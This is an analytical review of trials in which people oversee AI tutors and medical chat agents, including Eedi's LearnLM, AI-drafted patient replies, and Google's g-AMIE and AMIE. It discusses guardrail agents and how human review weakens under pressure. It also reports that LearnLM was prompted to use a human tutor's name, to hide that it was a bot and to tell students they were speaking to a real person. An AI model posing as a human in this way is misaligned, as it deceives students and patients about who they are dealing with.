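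Most of the evidence Zhai draws on for his theory of partnership is about perceptions. He cites research linking students' relationship with generative AI to their engagement and the benefits they perceive, and other work suggesting that adding an AI teammate can reduce a team's coordination, communication and trust. Neither finding shows whether students learn more from an AI partner.

To find that out, researchers would have to test students afterwards without the agent, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey. It probably also makes sense for students to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's. This takes a doctor extra minutes, but for a student that time would be part of the practice.

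## What happens when a person must approve each message the AI drafts?

When a professional must approve each message, the AI first drafts what the student or patient will read, and the professional then approves, edits or replaces the draft. The AI drafts every message without being asked, whereas Tutor CoPilot waits for a tutor's request. Researchers have studied this form of prior approval in online maths tutoring and in replies to patients' messages.

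| Step | Tutor supervising an AI in a maths chat | Clinician with AI-drafted replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Platform supplies the question and the wrong answer; AI and tutor read the chat | AI reads the message and sometimes parts of the record; clinician reads what they think they need |
| Interpret it | Platform names the likely misconception; AI and tutor interpret the student's replies | AI, in its draft; clinician |
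| Choose what to do | AI proposes; tutor decides | AI proposes; clinician decides |
| Carry it out | AI writes; tutor releases the message | AI writes; clinician edits and sends |
| Check the result | Tutor, from the student's next reply | Clinician, if the patient writes back or comes in |

The professional has the final say over every message, but can send the AI's wording with a single click. The logs don't show whether the tutor studied an approved draft or barely read it.

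### The trial in Eedi's classrooms

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, reports a seven-week trial in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Eedi is a British maths platform built on multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones that each correspond to a common misconception. The trial used LearnLM, a version of the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google trained further for teaching. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers.

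The trial randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Then, whenever one of the 74 got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform randomly assigned that tutoring session either to a tutor working alone or to a tutor supervising LearnLM. Students and tutors could therefore have both kinds of session. Students knew their tutors might use AI, but the screen didn't show when.

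LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it and a prediction of how well the student would do, so the model didn't have to diagnose the mistake from scratch. The prompt also included instructions to be Socratic, leading students to the answer with questions, and never to give the answer away. The tutor then revised each draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

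LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. The figure rises to 76.4% if it includes messages with edits of only one or two characters, which nearly always removed or changed an emoji. The median edit changed 59 characters, about the length of a short sentence. A typical supervised session had about eight turns, so tutors changed an average of about two AI messages per session. Although tutors sent most messages unchanged, sessions in which they changed nothing may have been fairly unusual.

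### Did the students learn more?

The researchers measured three outcomes and adjusted them for how well each student had done before the trial.

| Outcome | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

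Both kinds of tutoring were much better than hints at correcting the immediate mistake. The researchers counted students who cancelled a tutoring session before it began, and received a hint instead, as hint cases. If those students were less motivated, this makes hints look slightly worse than they are.

The third outcome, transfer to the next topic, attracted the most attention. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised session than after a session with a tutor alone, with a 95% Bayesian interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Under the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that interval. The researchers also report a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better than a tutor alone. This probability covers any advantage, including one too small to matter, and is compatible with an interval that includes zero. For comparison, students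 who had needed no help on the previous unit got the next question right 69.0% of the time.

The evidence may be weaker than the 93.6% suggests. The 704 sessions in this comparison came from at most 74 students. The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier performance but report no other adjustment for repeated sessions with the same student or tutor, so the interval may be too narrow. The comparison also includes only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after about 75% of the sessions with a tutor alone and 70% of the supervised ones. If struggling students were more likely to run out of time after a supervised session, the AI would look better than it was.

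The LearnLM Team describe the gain as more durable understanding, but a question answered later the same day can't show what students will remember in a month. An earlier two-year randomized trial of Eedi's platform itself, with 3,448 students, suggests that even a few weeks may be too short to judge. The trial, described in the company's newsletter *AI in Education #7*, found no clear difference after six months and a benefit only from twelve months on.

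Google made the model, Eedi runs the platform, and the two ran the study together. Eedi announced in a headline that supervised AI tutoring "outperforms" human-only support. That claim is too strong, because the interval for the result includes a small loss. The newsletter describes the trial more cautiously, as a small first study and not definitive proof.

### What the tutors changed

The researchers sorted the edits by their main purpose. The largest group, 44.3%, changed the pace of the conversation, usually to let a student move on. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after the student had found the answer. One tutor described students who said they understood and wanted to leave while the AI was still asking them to explain why. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or corrected its facts or context, and 19.5% changed its tone. Tutors toned down the emojis, which students found fake.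 They also greeted students they had helped before, since LearnLM had no information about earlier sessions.

These edits make the possible gain in transfer hard to explain. Bibi Groot, who led the study for Eedi, suspects that LearnLM's questions made students reflect on their own reasoning, while experienced tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. If she is right, the tutors' most common edit removed some of what made the AI effective. In one example, LearnLM drafted a question asking a student who had answered correctly to explain the answer in their own words, and the tutor replaced the question with the explanation.

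But the edits may instead have helped students learn by keeping them in the conversation long enough to benefit from the rest of it. Tutors reported that students got frustrated with the questions and lost interest. Supervised sessions also lasted longer, an average of 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, so the extra time may explain part of any gain.

The trial can't separate these explanations because it measured only the joint result. No student received LearnLM's drafts without a teacher's review, yet Stanford SCALE concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". To find out how well the AI teaches alone, researchers would need a third kind of session in which its messages went straight to students.

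The tutors may also have learned from the AI. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had picked up new ways of teaching. One used to try to identify a student's misconception herself, but now asked students what made them think their answer was right. Another compared the experience to watching a colleague teach. Because tutors also worked without the AI on the same days, they probably used some of these new habits in those sessions too, which would make the measured difference between sessions with and without the AI too small.

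A second trial keeps each student in one of four groups. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), one group gets static content, one gets a tutor alone, and two get supervised AI, one with information about the student's history and one without. The main outcome is a separate standardised test. Eedi's *Launched* reports that there are 1,525 students at ten schools and that a tutor reviews every AI message, so this trial can't show what the AI would achieve alone either. Tutors still change groups from day to day, so they can carry ideas from the AI's drafts into their own teaching.

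### Where the five errors came from

LearnLM's 3,617 messages contained five factual errors (0.1%) and nothing harmful, which is the trial's best-known safety result. The errors were minor. One message gave a student's answer as "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible", and another included a few Chinese characters.

However, the researchers found all five errors while studying drafts that tutors had changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a preliminary reason for each edit, and researchers developed a set of categories from these reasons. Two expert tutors then reviewed each pair of original and edited messages and flagged anything wrong or harmful. The LearnLM Team describe no similar check of the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved unchanged, which had no edited versions for comparison.

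The five errors are therefore only the ones tutors caught. Any they missed would be among the approved drafts and not counted. The true error rate may still be very low, because the tutors were maths teachers checking school maths and the platform had the correct answers. But the study can't show how many errors the tutors missed, which is what a school would most want to know about this form of oversight. A teacher who wasn't involved in the trial could get a reasonable estimate by checking a random sample of the approved drafts.

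Even if someone had read all 3,617 drafts and found none harmful, the true rate could still be one harmful message in 1,200, assuming the messages were independent. Eedi reports zero safeguarding issues in "over 3,000 conversations", but these were messages from several hundred conversations.

### How many chats can one tutor supervise?

Approving a message should be quicker than writing one, so a supervising tutor may be able to help more students at once. Fourteen of the 17 tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial couldn't measure whether tutors helped more students at once because they moved between supervising and tutoring within the same hour, so the researchers ran an informal test afterwards.

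In a test of how many chats a tutor could handle at once, tutors supervising the AI model LearnLM reached an average of 3.5, compared with 2.3 for tutors working alone. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played students and started a new chat every minute. The test ended when the working tutor pressed a help button or left a chat unanswered for more than a minute.

Tutors supervising the AI handled about 50% more chats at once (3.5 instead of 2.3), but each session took longer (5.1 minutes instead of 3.9). At that pace, a tutor gets through about 41 sessions an hour instead of about 35, an increase of 16%. At typical British tutoring rates, the estimated cost per session falls from about £1.00 to £0.86.

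These estimates are probably optimistic. The test recorded how many chats tutors had when they reached their limit, and few people could work at their limit for a whole school day. It also didn't measure how carefully the tutors read the drafts when they were busiest. A tutor with four students waiting has more reason to approve a mediocre message, so some of the extra capacity could come from weaker oversight.

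The AI costs less than half a penny per session, so nearly all of the remaining £0.86 pays for the tutor's time. Large savings are possible only if tutors stop checking every message. Eedi intends to move toward letting the AI run independently, with a person stepping in when a conversation goes off track.

Letting the AI send messages without approval would also change what students can truthfully be told. In the trial, the prompt included a human tutor's name for LearnLM to use, an instruction not to reveal that it was a bot, and a ready-made reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That claim is at least partly true while a teacher reads and releases every message, but it would be false if the AI sent its own.

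### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. The number of these messages is rising and may be linked to burnout among staff, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* by English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024). Health systems have responded with software that drafts the replies.

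*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. Raters often judged the AI's replies to be as clear and informative as clinicians' own, and sometimes more empathetic. In real clinics, however, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, and the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. The evidence on time saved was inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

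*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* offers one reason for the small savings. In this observational study, at a hospital where staff don't work in English, clinicians used the draft as a starting point for 58% of messages. They wrote faster when they kept a good part of it, but they also spent longer reading before they began to reply, so their total time in the inbox was about the same. The faster writing may not be entirely due to the drafts, because clinicians may have chosen to use them for the simplest questions.

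Eedi's tutors faced a similar trade-off, and their sessions also got longer with AI. They could still help more students because a tutor spends much of a chat waiting for the student to type, and can use that time to review a draft for another student. A doctor who answers messages one after another doesn't have this waiting time, so a draft saves time only if reading and correcting it is faster than writing a reply.

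The tutors also approved far more drafts unchanged than clinicians did. LearnLM's task was unusually narrow, because the question, the wrong answer and the misconception were all known. A patient may ask about three problems in one message, and a good reply may depend on last year's test results. For this reason, several studies in the scoping review recommend giving the model more context, such as details from the clinician's latest assessment.

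### How a draft shapes the reply

Clinicians who use a draft tend to keep most of it. In the hospital study, when they kept more than a tenth of the draft, about 86% of it ended up in the message. Drafts can therefore strongly influence what patients read, even after a clinician edits them.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives examples of physicians editing AI drafts. In one, the physician left the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. In another, a patient had written about knee and elbow pain and test results. The AI drafted a 103-word reply, and the physician sent 59 words.

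The second draft ended with a notice that part of the message had been generated automatically and that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The software wrote this notice before anyone had reviewed the draft, so a clinician who sends the draft unread falsely assures the patient that someone has checked it.

A doctor reviewing a draft may notice its errors more easily than its omissions. Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril asks for another three months' supply, and the AI drafts a reply agreeing to it because recent blood-pressure readings are fine. Every sentence is accurate, but the draft doesn't mention the patient's daily ibuprofen or overdue kidney test. The doctor may only check whether the sentences are true, whereas writing the reply from scratch would require thinking about what to include.

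Good writing can make this worse. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy and readability but were not significantly different in accuracy. This is weak evidence, since the study used only 20 replies and an old model, but a reader who assumes a warm, clear reply is also medically careful could easily be wrong.

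A medically correct reply about a teenager's medication can still do harm if it goes to a parent. The same review describes a study by Tse and colleagues of messages sent through the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, where the writer may be a parent. GPT-4 recognised that a parent was writing in 76% of the messages parents sent, and it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. Clinicians who approve these drafts have to check who wrote the message as well as what the reply says, even through hundreds of drafts where nothing is wrong.

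## What happens when the AI interviews the patient and a doctor makes the decision?

An agent can interview a patient alone, as long as it gives no advice, and a doctor can later review the case and decide what to tell the patient. The doctor then doesn't have to follow the conversation and approve every message. Google designed g-AMIE to work this way. It is a guardrailed version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research agent that interviews patients by text chat. Google has also tested a version that is allowed to suggest diagnoses to real patients while a doctor watches every conversation live.

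| Step | g-AMIE, with actors | AMIE before urgent-care visits |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Agent interviews the patient | Agent interviews the patient; treating doctor asks more and examines |
| Interpret it | Agent proposes diagnoses; overseeing doctor revises them | Agent suggests possible diagnoses; treating doctor makes the diagnosis |
| Choose what to do | Agent proposes a plan; overseeing doctor decides | Treating doctor |
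| Carry it out | Overseeing doctor releases a message to the patient | Treating doctor |
| Check the result | Not part of the trial | Clinic's usual follow-up |
| Oversight of the agent | Prior approval of the whole case | Live monitoring by a separate doctor |

A doctor makes the final decision in both arrangements. But with g-AMIE, the doctor may never speak to the patient, so the decision depends heavily on what the agent asked.

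### How g-AMIE divides the work

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define individual medical advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test, a medicine or a referral. g-AMIE works out both during the interview but must not share them with the patient.

The interview has three phases. In the first, the agent asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, family history and medicines, and updates a summary before each reply. Once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a turn limit, it moves to the second phase and asks questions that could help distinguish between the diagnoses. If the patient has a dry cough, for example, it might ask about fever, which would suggest an infection, and about blood-pressure tablets such as lisinopril,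 which can cause a cough. In the last phase, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, invites questions and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

Worried patients often ask what is wrong with them, and a model trained to be helpful may tell them. A second program, the guardrail agent, therefore checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, up to three times so that the patient doesn't wait too long. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a later Google system in which, similarly, one agent talks to the patient and another watches the conversation.

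It isn't always clear what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. The model behind the guardrail agent classified about 96% of the turns correctly, but "correctly" here means matching the labels from the two students who agreed with each other most. The researchers also used these conversations to refine the agent's instructions, so the agent may do worse on new conversations.

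After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (possible diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan. It writes the first two sections, then the other two, and finally a draft message to the patient, so an early omission can affect what follows. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder.

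The overseeing doctor reviews the transcript, the note and the draft message on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either release the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Doctors who used the screen wanted more choices, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or calling an ambulance.

The lack of an emergency option matters because the doctor's approval comes later. Read literally, the ban on individual advice would stop g-AMIE from telling someone with a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital immediately. A clinic that used this system would need an exception for emergencies or a doctor who reviews urgent cases within minutes. K Health, an online clinic that Vedadi and colleagues describe, divides the work in a similar way. A chatbot conducts the first interview and suggests diagnoses and treatments,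 and clinicians review the transcript but also deal with the patient directly.

### The trial with actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. An actor played each case three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a doctor's supervision. The median experience was 4.5 years for the 20 doctors, eight years for the ten nurse practitioners, and six years for the ten physician assistants.

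The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the cases without being told who had interviewed the patient. They may sometimes have guessed, because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. A separate panel of doctors then rated the interviews, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

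| Outcome | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer released the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

g-AMIE was about as good at withholding advice as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When an actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, it replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis. One of the early-career doctors, by contrast, told a pregnant patient with epilepsy to have a blood test so that the dose of her medicine could be adjusted. Other cases were less clear. g-AMIE told one patient that a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably advice. Only one person rated each case for this, so small differences between the groups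 mean little.

g-AMIE's clearest advantage was in diagnosis. Its questions covered 64% of the warning signs on a checklist for each case, compared with 40% and 52% in the two groups of clinicians. The software that scored the diagnoses ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as g-AMIE, which could have favoured it, but the human raters also preferred g-AMIE's diagnoses. The advantage in treatment planning was much smaller. g-AMIE's plans contained 38.5% of the steps that the case writers recommended, compared with 32.9% for the doctors and 34.1% for the other clinicians, who were also better at recommending suitable follow-up.

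### An unfamiliar job for the clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these results as a fair comparison. They designed the work around what AI does well, and none of the clinicians had trained for it. Doctors learn to connect their questions to possible diagnoses, which they normally discuss with the patient. Having to withhold those diagnoses may have disrupted their reasoning as well as their conversation. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, acknowledge that the trial probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly.

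Having to type may have lowered the clinicians' scores considerably. In a small pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), software scored doctors' history-taking at 57.5% when they typed and 77.5% when they talked to the patient. AMIE scored 78.3% both ways. If typing had a similar effect in g-AMIE's trial, much of g-AMIE's lead in interviewing might disappear once the clinicians could speak. The trial is good evidence that an agent can do this job, but poor evidence that it is better than a clinician working normally.

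### Did the overseers improve the cases?

Across all three groups, the overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. They often added tests or recommended more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's long notes.

However, the raters judged that the overseeing doctors' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of 60 cases (21.7%), better in four (6.7%) and neither better nor worse in 43. The edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 20% of cases for the early-career doctors and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

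Some of this difference could be regression toward the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. g-AMIE's diagnoses started with higher ratings, so they had less room to improve and more room to fall. But that wouldn't explain why the raters often objected to the overseers' work. They considered the overseer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in 43.3% they thought the overseer had edited the message to the patient inappropriately. They considered the decisions appropriate even less often in the other two groups, at 28% and 40%.

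The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or got wrong. Their edits tended to improve its recommendations for follow-up but worsen its choice of tests, which had already been good.

The raters may also have been wrong in some cases, or had a different purpose in mind from the overseers. In interviews, overseers described editing the notes for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff. One common edit removed g-AMIE's reasons for its diagnoses. A rater judging the quality of the reasoning might mark down the shorter note, even though a busy doctor might welcome it. The overseers also had no training in the task.

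Raters judged the joint result favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% for the early-career doctors and 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Most of that advantage seems to come from g-AMIE's interviews and notes, since the same pool of overseers reviewed all three groups. A doctor's approval means a licensed person is accountable for the decision, which is one of Google's reasons for requiring it. Approval may also prevent rare but disastrous mistakes, which 60 cases are too few to measure. But the trial offers little evidence that it improves the result in ordinary cases.

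### The 40% saving in doctors' time

Overseers took about 40% less time to review one of g-AMIE's cases than doctors took to carry out a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025). Differences between the two studies' doctors or cases could account for part of the gap.

The comparison is also with doctors who consult by typing. Suppose a typed consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a saving of 40%. g-AMIE's overseers declined to release the messages for 6.7% of patients. If that share of patients also needed a full consultation, the average would rise to about 13.3 minutes and the saving would fall to about a third. If a doctor could deal with the same patient in 13 minutes by talking, there would be no saving.

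Overseers also spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because the notes were longer. The seven overseers interviewed found the editing mentally demanding, so a doctor might not keep up the same pace through a whole day of reviews. Shorter notes would probably help, but they would have to keep the details an overseer needs to notice a mistake.

### AMIE with real patients

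Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE at a large primary care practice in Boston from April to November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent-care appointment for a new, non-emergency problem chatted with it up to five days beforehand. This version ran on the newer Gemini 2.5 models and, unlike g-AMIE, told patients the possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor.

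Each case involved two doctors, one supervising the agent and the other treating the patient. The supervisor watched the chat through a video call in which the patient shared their screen, and could interrupt at any time. The treating doctor received the transcript and a summary, saw the patient as usual, and made the diagnosis and treatment plan. The supervisor had no part in deciding the treatment.

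The supervisors, seven specialists in internal medicine, had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- they were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the patient became very distressed because of the AI
- they saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient asked to stop

The third rule leaves a lot to the supervisor's judgement, so it can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but two supervisors might disagree about when to stop the same chat. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes. The researchers paused recruitment after the first ten patients to review the transcripts, and found no need to change the rules.

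### No stops, but some corrections

No supervisor had to stop a chat, but in the March 2026 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report three cases in which a supervisor spoke up. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The study has since appeared in *The Lancet*. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that researchers flagged one hallucination (a false statement by the AI) and clarified clinical points in five cases.

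None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true share that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. A supervisor might also have missed a problem. As a partial check, doctors read transcripts of chats they hadn't supervised. They rated nearly all of them favourably, although AMIE sometimes asked too little about past illnesses, medicines or family history.

The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already redirected emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem. Nobody needed to go from the chat to emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise a patient who did. Two people who should have been excluded still began a chat, one who was pregnant and one who wanted help for a mental health problem. Both had booked the appointment for a different problem from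 the one they wanted to discuss, so screening at booking can't catch everyone.

The supervision limited who could take part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen. Many also needed help setting this up. Of the 114 people who started, seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the study's procedure, and five more because the system failed. At least half of the participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent-care visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to report. These patients might benefit most from a thorough interview before a short appointment, but the study included relatively few of them.

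### How accurate was AMIE?

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's answers reviewed the patient's records to decide on the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched that diagnosis for 56% of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. The diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% of them and its first seven for 90%. A very close suggestion counted as a match even if it wasn't exact.

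The 90% figure is useful if the aim is to give a doctor a complete list. But patients saw the list too, and most of the suggestions on a list of seven must be wrong. One treating doctor rated the preparation with AMIE as somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the doctor worried that seeing lymphoma, a type of cancer, on the list might have made the patient anxious.

The final diagnoses weren't fully independent of AMIE either. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, which often rested on the treating doctor's opinion. That doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit and been influenced by it, which would make AMIE look more accurate. AMIE did slightly better for these 52 patients, but its accuracy was also high for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

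AMIE's confidence did not indicate whether its first choice was correct. It rose during the conversation either way, so a supervisor who used it to choose which cases to check would probably miss many of the mistakes.

Brodeur and colleagues also asked doctors to compare AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. The reviewers considered the diagnoses equally good in 67 of 98 cases, preferred the treating doctor's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. They rated the plans about equally safe and appropriate, but found the treating doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The treating doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record and AMIE's transcript. AMIE did well with much less information, but the comparison can't show how the doctors would have done without AMIE's transcript.

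### What patients and clinicians thought

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still more positive after they had seen their doctor. They described AMIE as easy to understand and less intimidating than a clinician. However, fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy. The supervisor talked to patients before the second survey, so a reassuring conversation with a doctor may explain some of the improvement.

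The treating doctors completed surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found this material helpful for preparation in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. Some told interviewers that they could spend less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them and discussing treatment. Others found it inefficient to read about a patient days before the visit and then prepare again on the day. The supervisors were also positive, but warned that doctors might rely on AMIE too much or anchor on its diagnoses.

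### No comparison group

Every patient in this single-arm study used AMIE. Without a similar group who had ordinary appointments, we can't tell whether AMIE made visits shorter, diagnoses more accurate or patients healthier. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI* that the study therefore can't show how well AMIE works compared with usual care. The doctors believed that AMIE changed their decisions, which is a good reason to run a controlled trial, but some of those changes could have been for the worse.

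The study also can't show that AMIE would be as safe without a supervisor. Patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or confront it with things they had read online. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and the g-AMIE trial, so an independent trial would be especially valuable.

Live monitoring in this form also takes a lot of doctors' time, because one doctor has to watch the whole chat before another sees the patient. A review like g-AMIE's takes less time and can wait until the doctor is free, but the doctor can't interrupt a conversation that is going wrong. To compare the two forms of oversight fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign patients of the same agent to one or the other, then count the errors that reached patients and the minutes doctors spent.

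## Who decides when a person steps in?

Watching AMIE's conversations live took a doctor's full attention for each patient. Schools and screening programmes can rarely provide that, so software handles the routine work while one person looks after many learners or patients. Someone then has to decide which of them get that person's attention, and when.

| What brings the person in | Tutoring example | Health example | Main weakness |
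|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Each student sees a tutor every other day | A nurse phones every patient a week after a new prescription | Ignores what happens on the day |
| The professional's own initiative | A tutor looks in on students | A doctor chooses which records to open | Nobody can look everywhere |
| A request from the learner or patient | A student raises a hand | A patient asks for a person | People who need help may not ask |
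| A signal from the software | A screen marks a student as stuck | A risk score sends a scan to a second reader | The software may miss the problem |

Most real programmes combine these.

### Tutors who approach and tutors who wait

In hybrid human-AI tutoring, students practise with software while human tutors follow their progress and help where needed. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at a middle school in the eastern United States. The students used IXL, an adaptive maths program that chooses problems and skills based on how well a student is doing. IXL is a simpler kind of AI than the chatbots in the trials described so far.

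In autumn 2024, the students practised with IXL alone. In spring, trained university students joined them on Zoom as tutors twice a week, and each student worked in a separate virtual room for about 30 minutes. Students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test received proactive tutoring. Each tutor visited about four students' rooms without waiting to be asked, which allowed about 7.5 minutes per student. Students at or above the median received reactive tutoring, in which one tutor covered about ten students, came only when a student asked, and spent one to three minutes with each.

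This policy combined three of the four ways of allotting attention. A fixed rule determined which kind of help a student got. The tutor decided when to step in for the weaker students, and the stronger students decided for themselves when to get help. One group also got more minutes of help than the other, so any difference between them could come from the extra time as well as from who initiated the help.

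Gurung and colleagues gave the most weight to results from the 287 students closest to the median. Compared with autumn, these students spent 25% more time practising in spring (about 1.3 hours over ten school weeks) and became proficient in 36% more skills (about six).

Their growth on MAP, a standardized test, improved by 61% of the growth that national norms predict for the period. Students near the median went from about 1.3 times the expected growth in autumn to about 1.9 times in spring. The norm for spring is only three or four points, so the improvement is about two points on a test where the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 13 to 18 points. For the whole sample, the improvement was 26%, with a p-value of .086. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below .05.

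Near the median, test growth improved more with proactive tutoring than with reactive tutoring, by 75% of the expected growth (p = .065). The estimate for the whole sample was similar, and the evidence for it was stronger (p = .010). The reactive group's own test growth showed little sign of improving, with an estimated small, uncertain gain near the median and a slight loss in the whole sample. But across the whole sample, the reactive group improved more than the proactive group on IXL's own measure, by about 2.6 skills. The policy may therefore have narrowed the gap between the groups on the standardized test while widening it on IXL's measure.

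### Comparing students on either side of the median

Gurung and colleagues used a difference-in-discontinuities design. Students just below and just above the median are nearly alike, so if their results suddenly differ at the median, the kind of tutoring is a likely cause. But a difference might have existed before the tutors arrived, so they also used the autumn results. Suppose students just below the median grew one point less than those just above it in autumn, and half a point more in spring. The estimated effect of proactive rather than reactive tutoring would be 1.5 points.

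At the median, where students were divided between reactive and proactive tutoring, the study found no significant difference in test growth (p = .579). Gurung and colleagues take this as a sign that the median was a suitable place to divide them. But the estimate is very imprecise. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about 1.5 times the expected growth in favour of reactive tutoring to 0.8 times in favour of proactive tutoring. They also suggest that proactive help matters more the further a student is below the median, which is plausible but also uncertain (p = .247).

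The design has a more serious weakness for judging whether the human tutors helped at all. No group continued with the software alone in spring, so the gains of 25%, 36% and 61% come from comparing the same students at two times of year. If teachers also pushed students to practise more as the state tests approached, any resulting gains would be wrongly attributed to the tutors.

The test result also depends heavily on the norms. Under them, expected growth is four to six points between the September and December tests, and three or four between December and April. Multiplying these by the reported rates suggests that students near the median gained about as many points in autumn as in spring. Spring looks better because less growth is expected in a shorter period. That adjustment is reasonable, but the December test ends the first period and starts the second, so if students did unusually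 badly that day, autumn would look worse and spring better. Growth also varied widely between grades. Between winter and spring, the average score rose by 13 points in the fifth grade and only three in the sixth, even though both had the same kind of tutoring.

A randomized trial with a concurrent AI-only group would avoid most of these problems. The Overdeck Family Foundation describes trials led by Stanford SCALE in which 355 students in grades 1 to 5 used an AI literacy tutor either independently or with a human tutor's support. The human tutors encouraged students to take part and helped with technical problems. Use remained low, and the software did not improve reading achievement. Those students were younger and learning a different subject, so the trials don't contradict the maths results. But they show that adding a person doesn't reliably fix low use.

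### Will students ask for help?

Reactive help takes little of the tutor's time because the tutor helps only students who ask. It works well if students know when they are stuck and are willing to say so.

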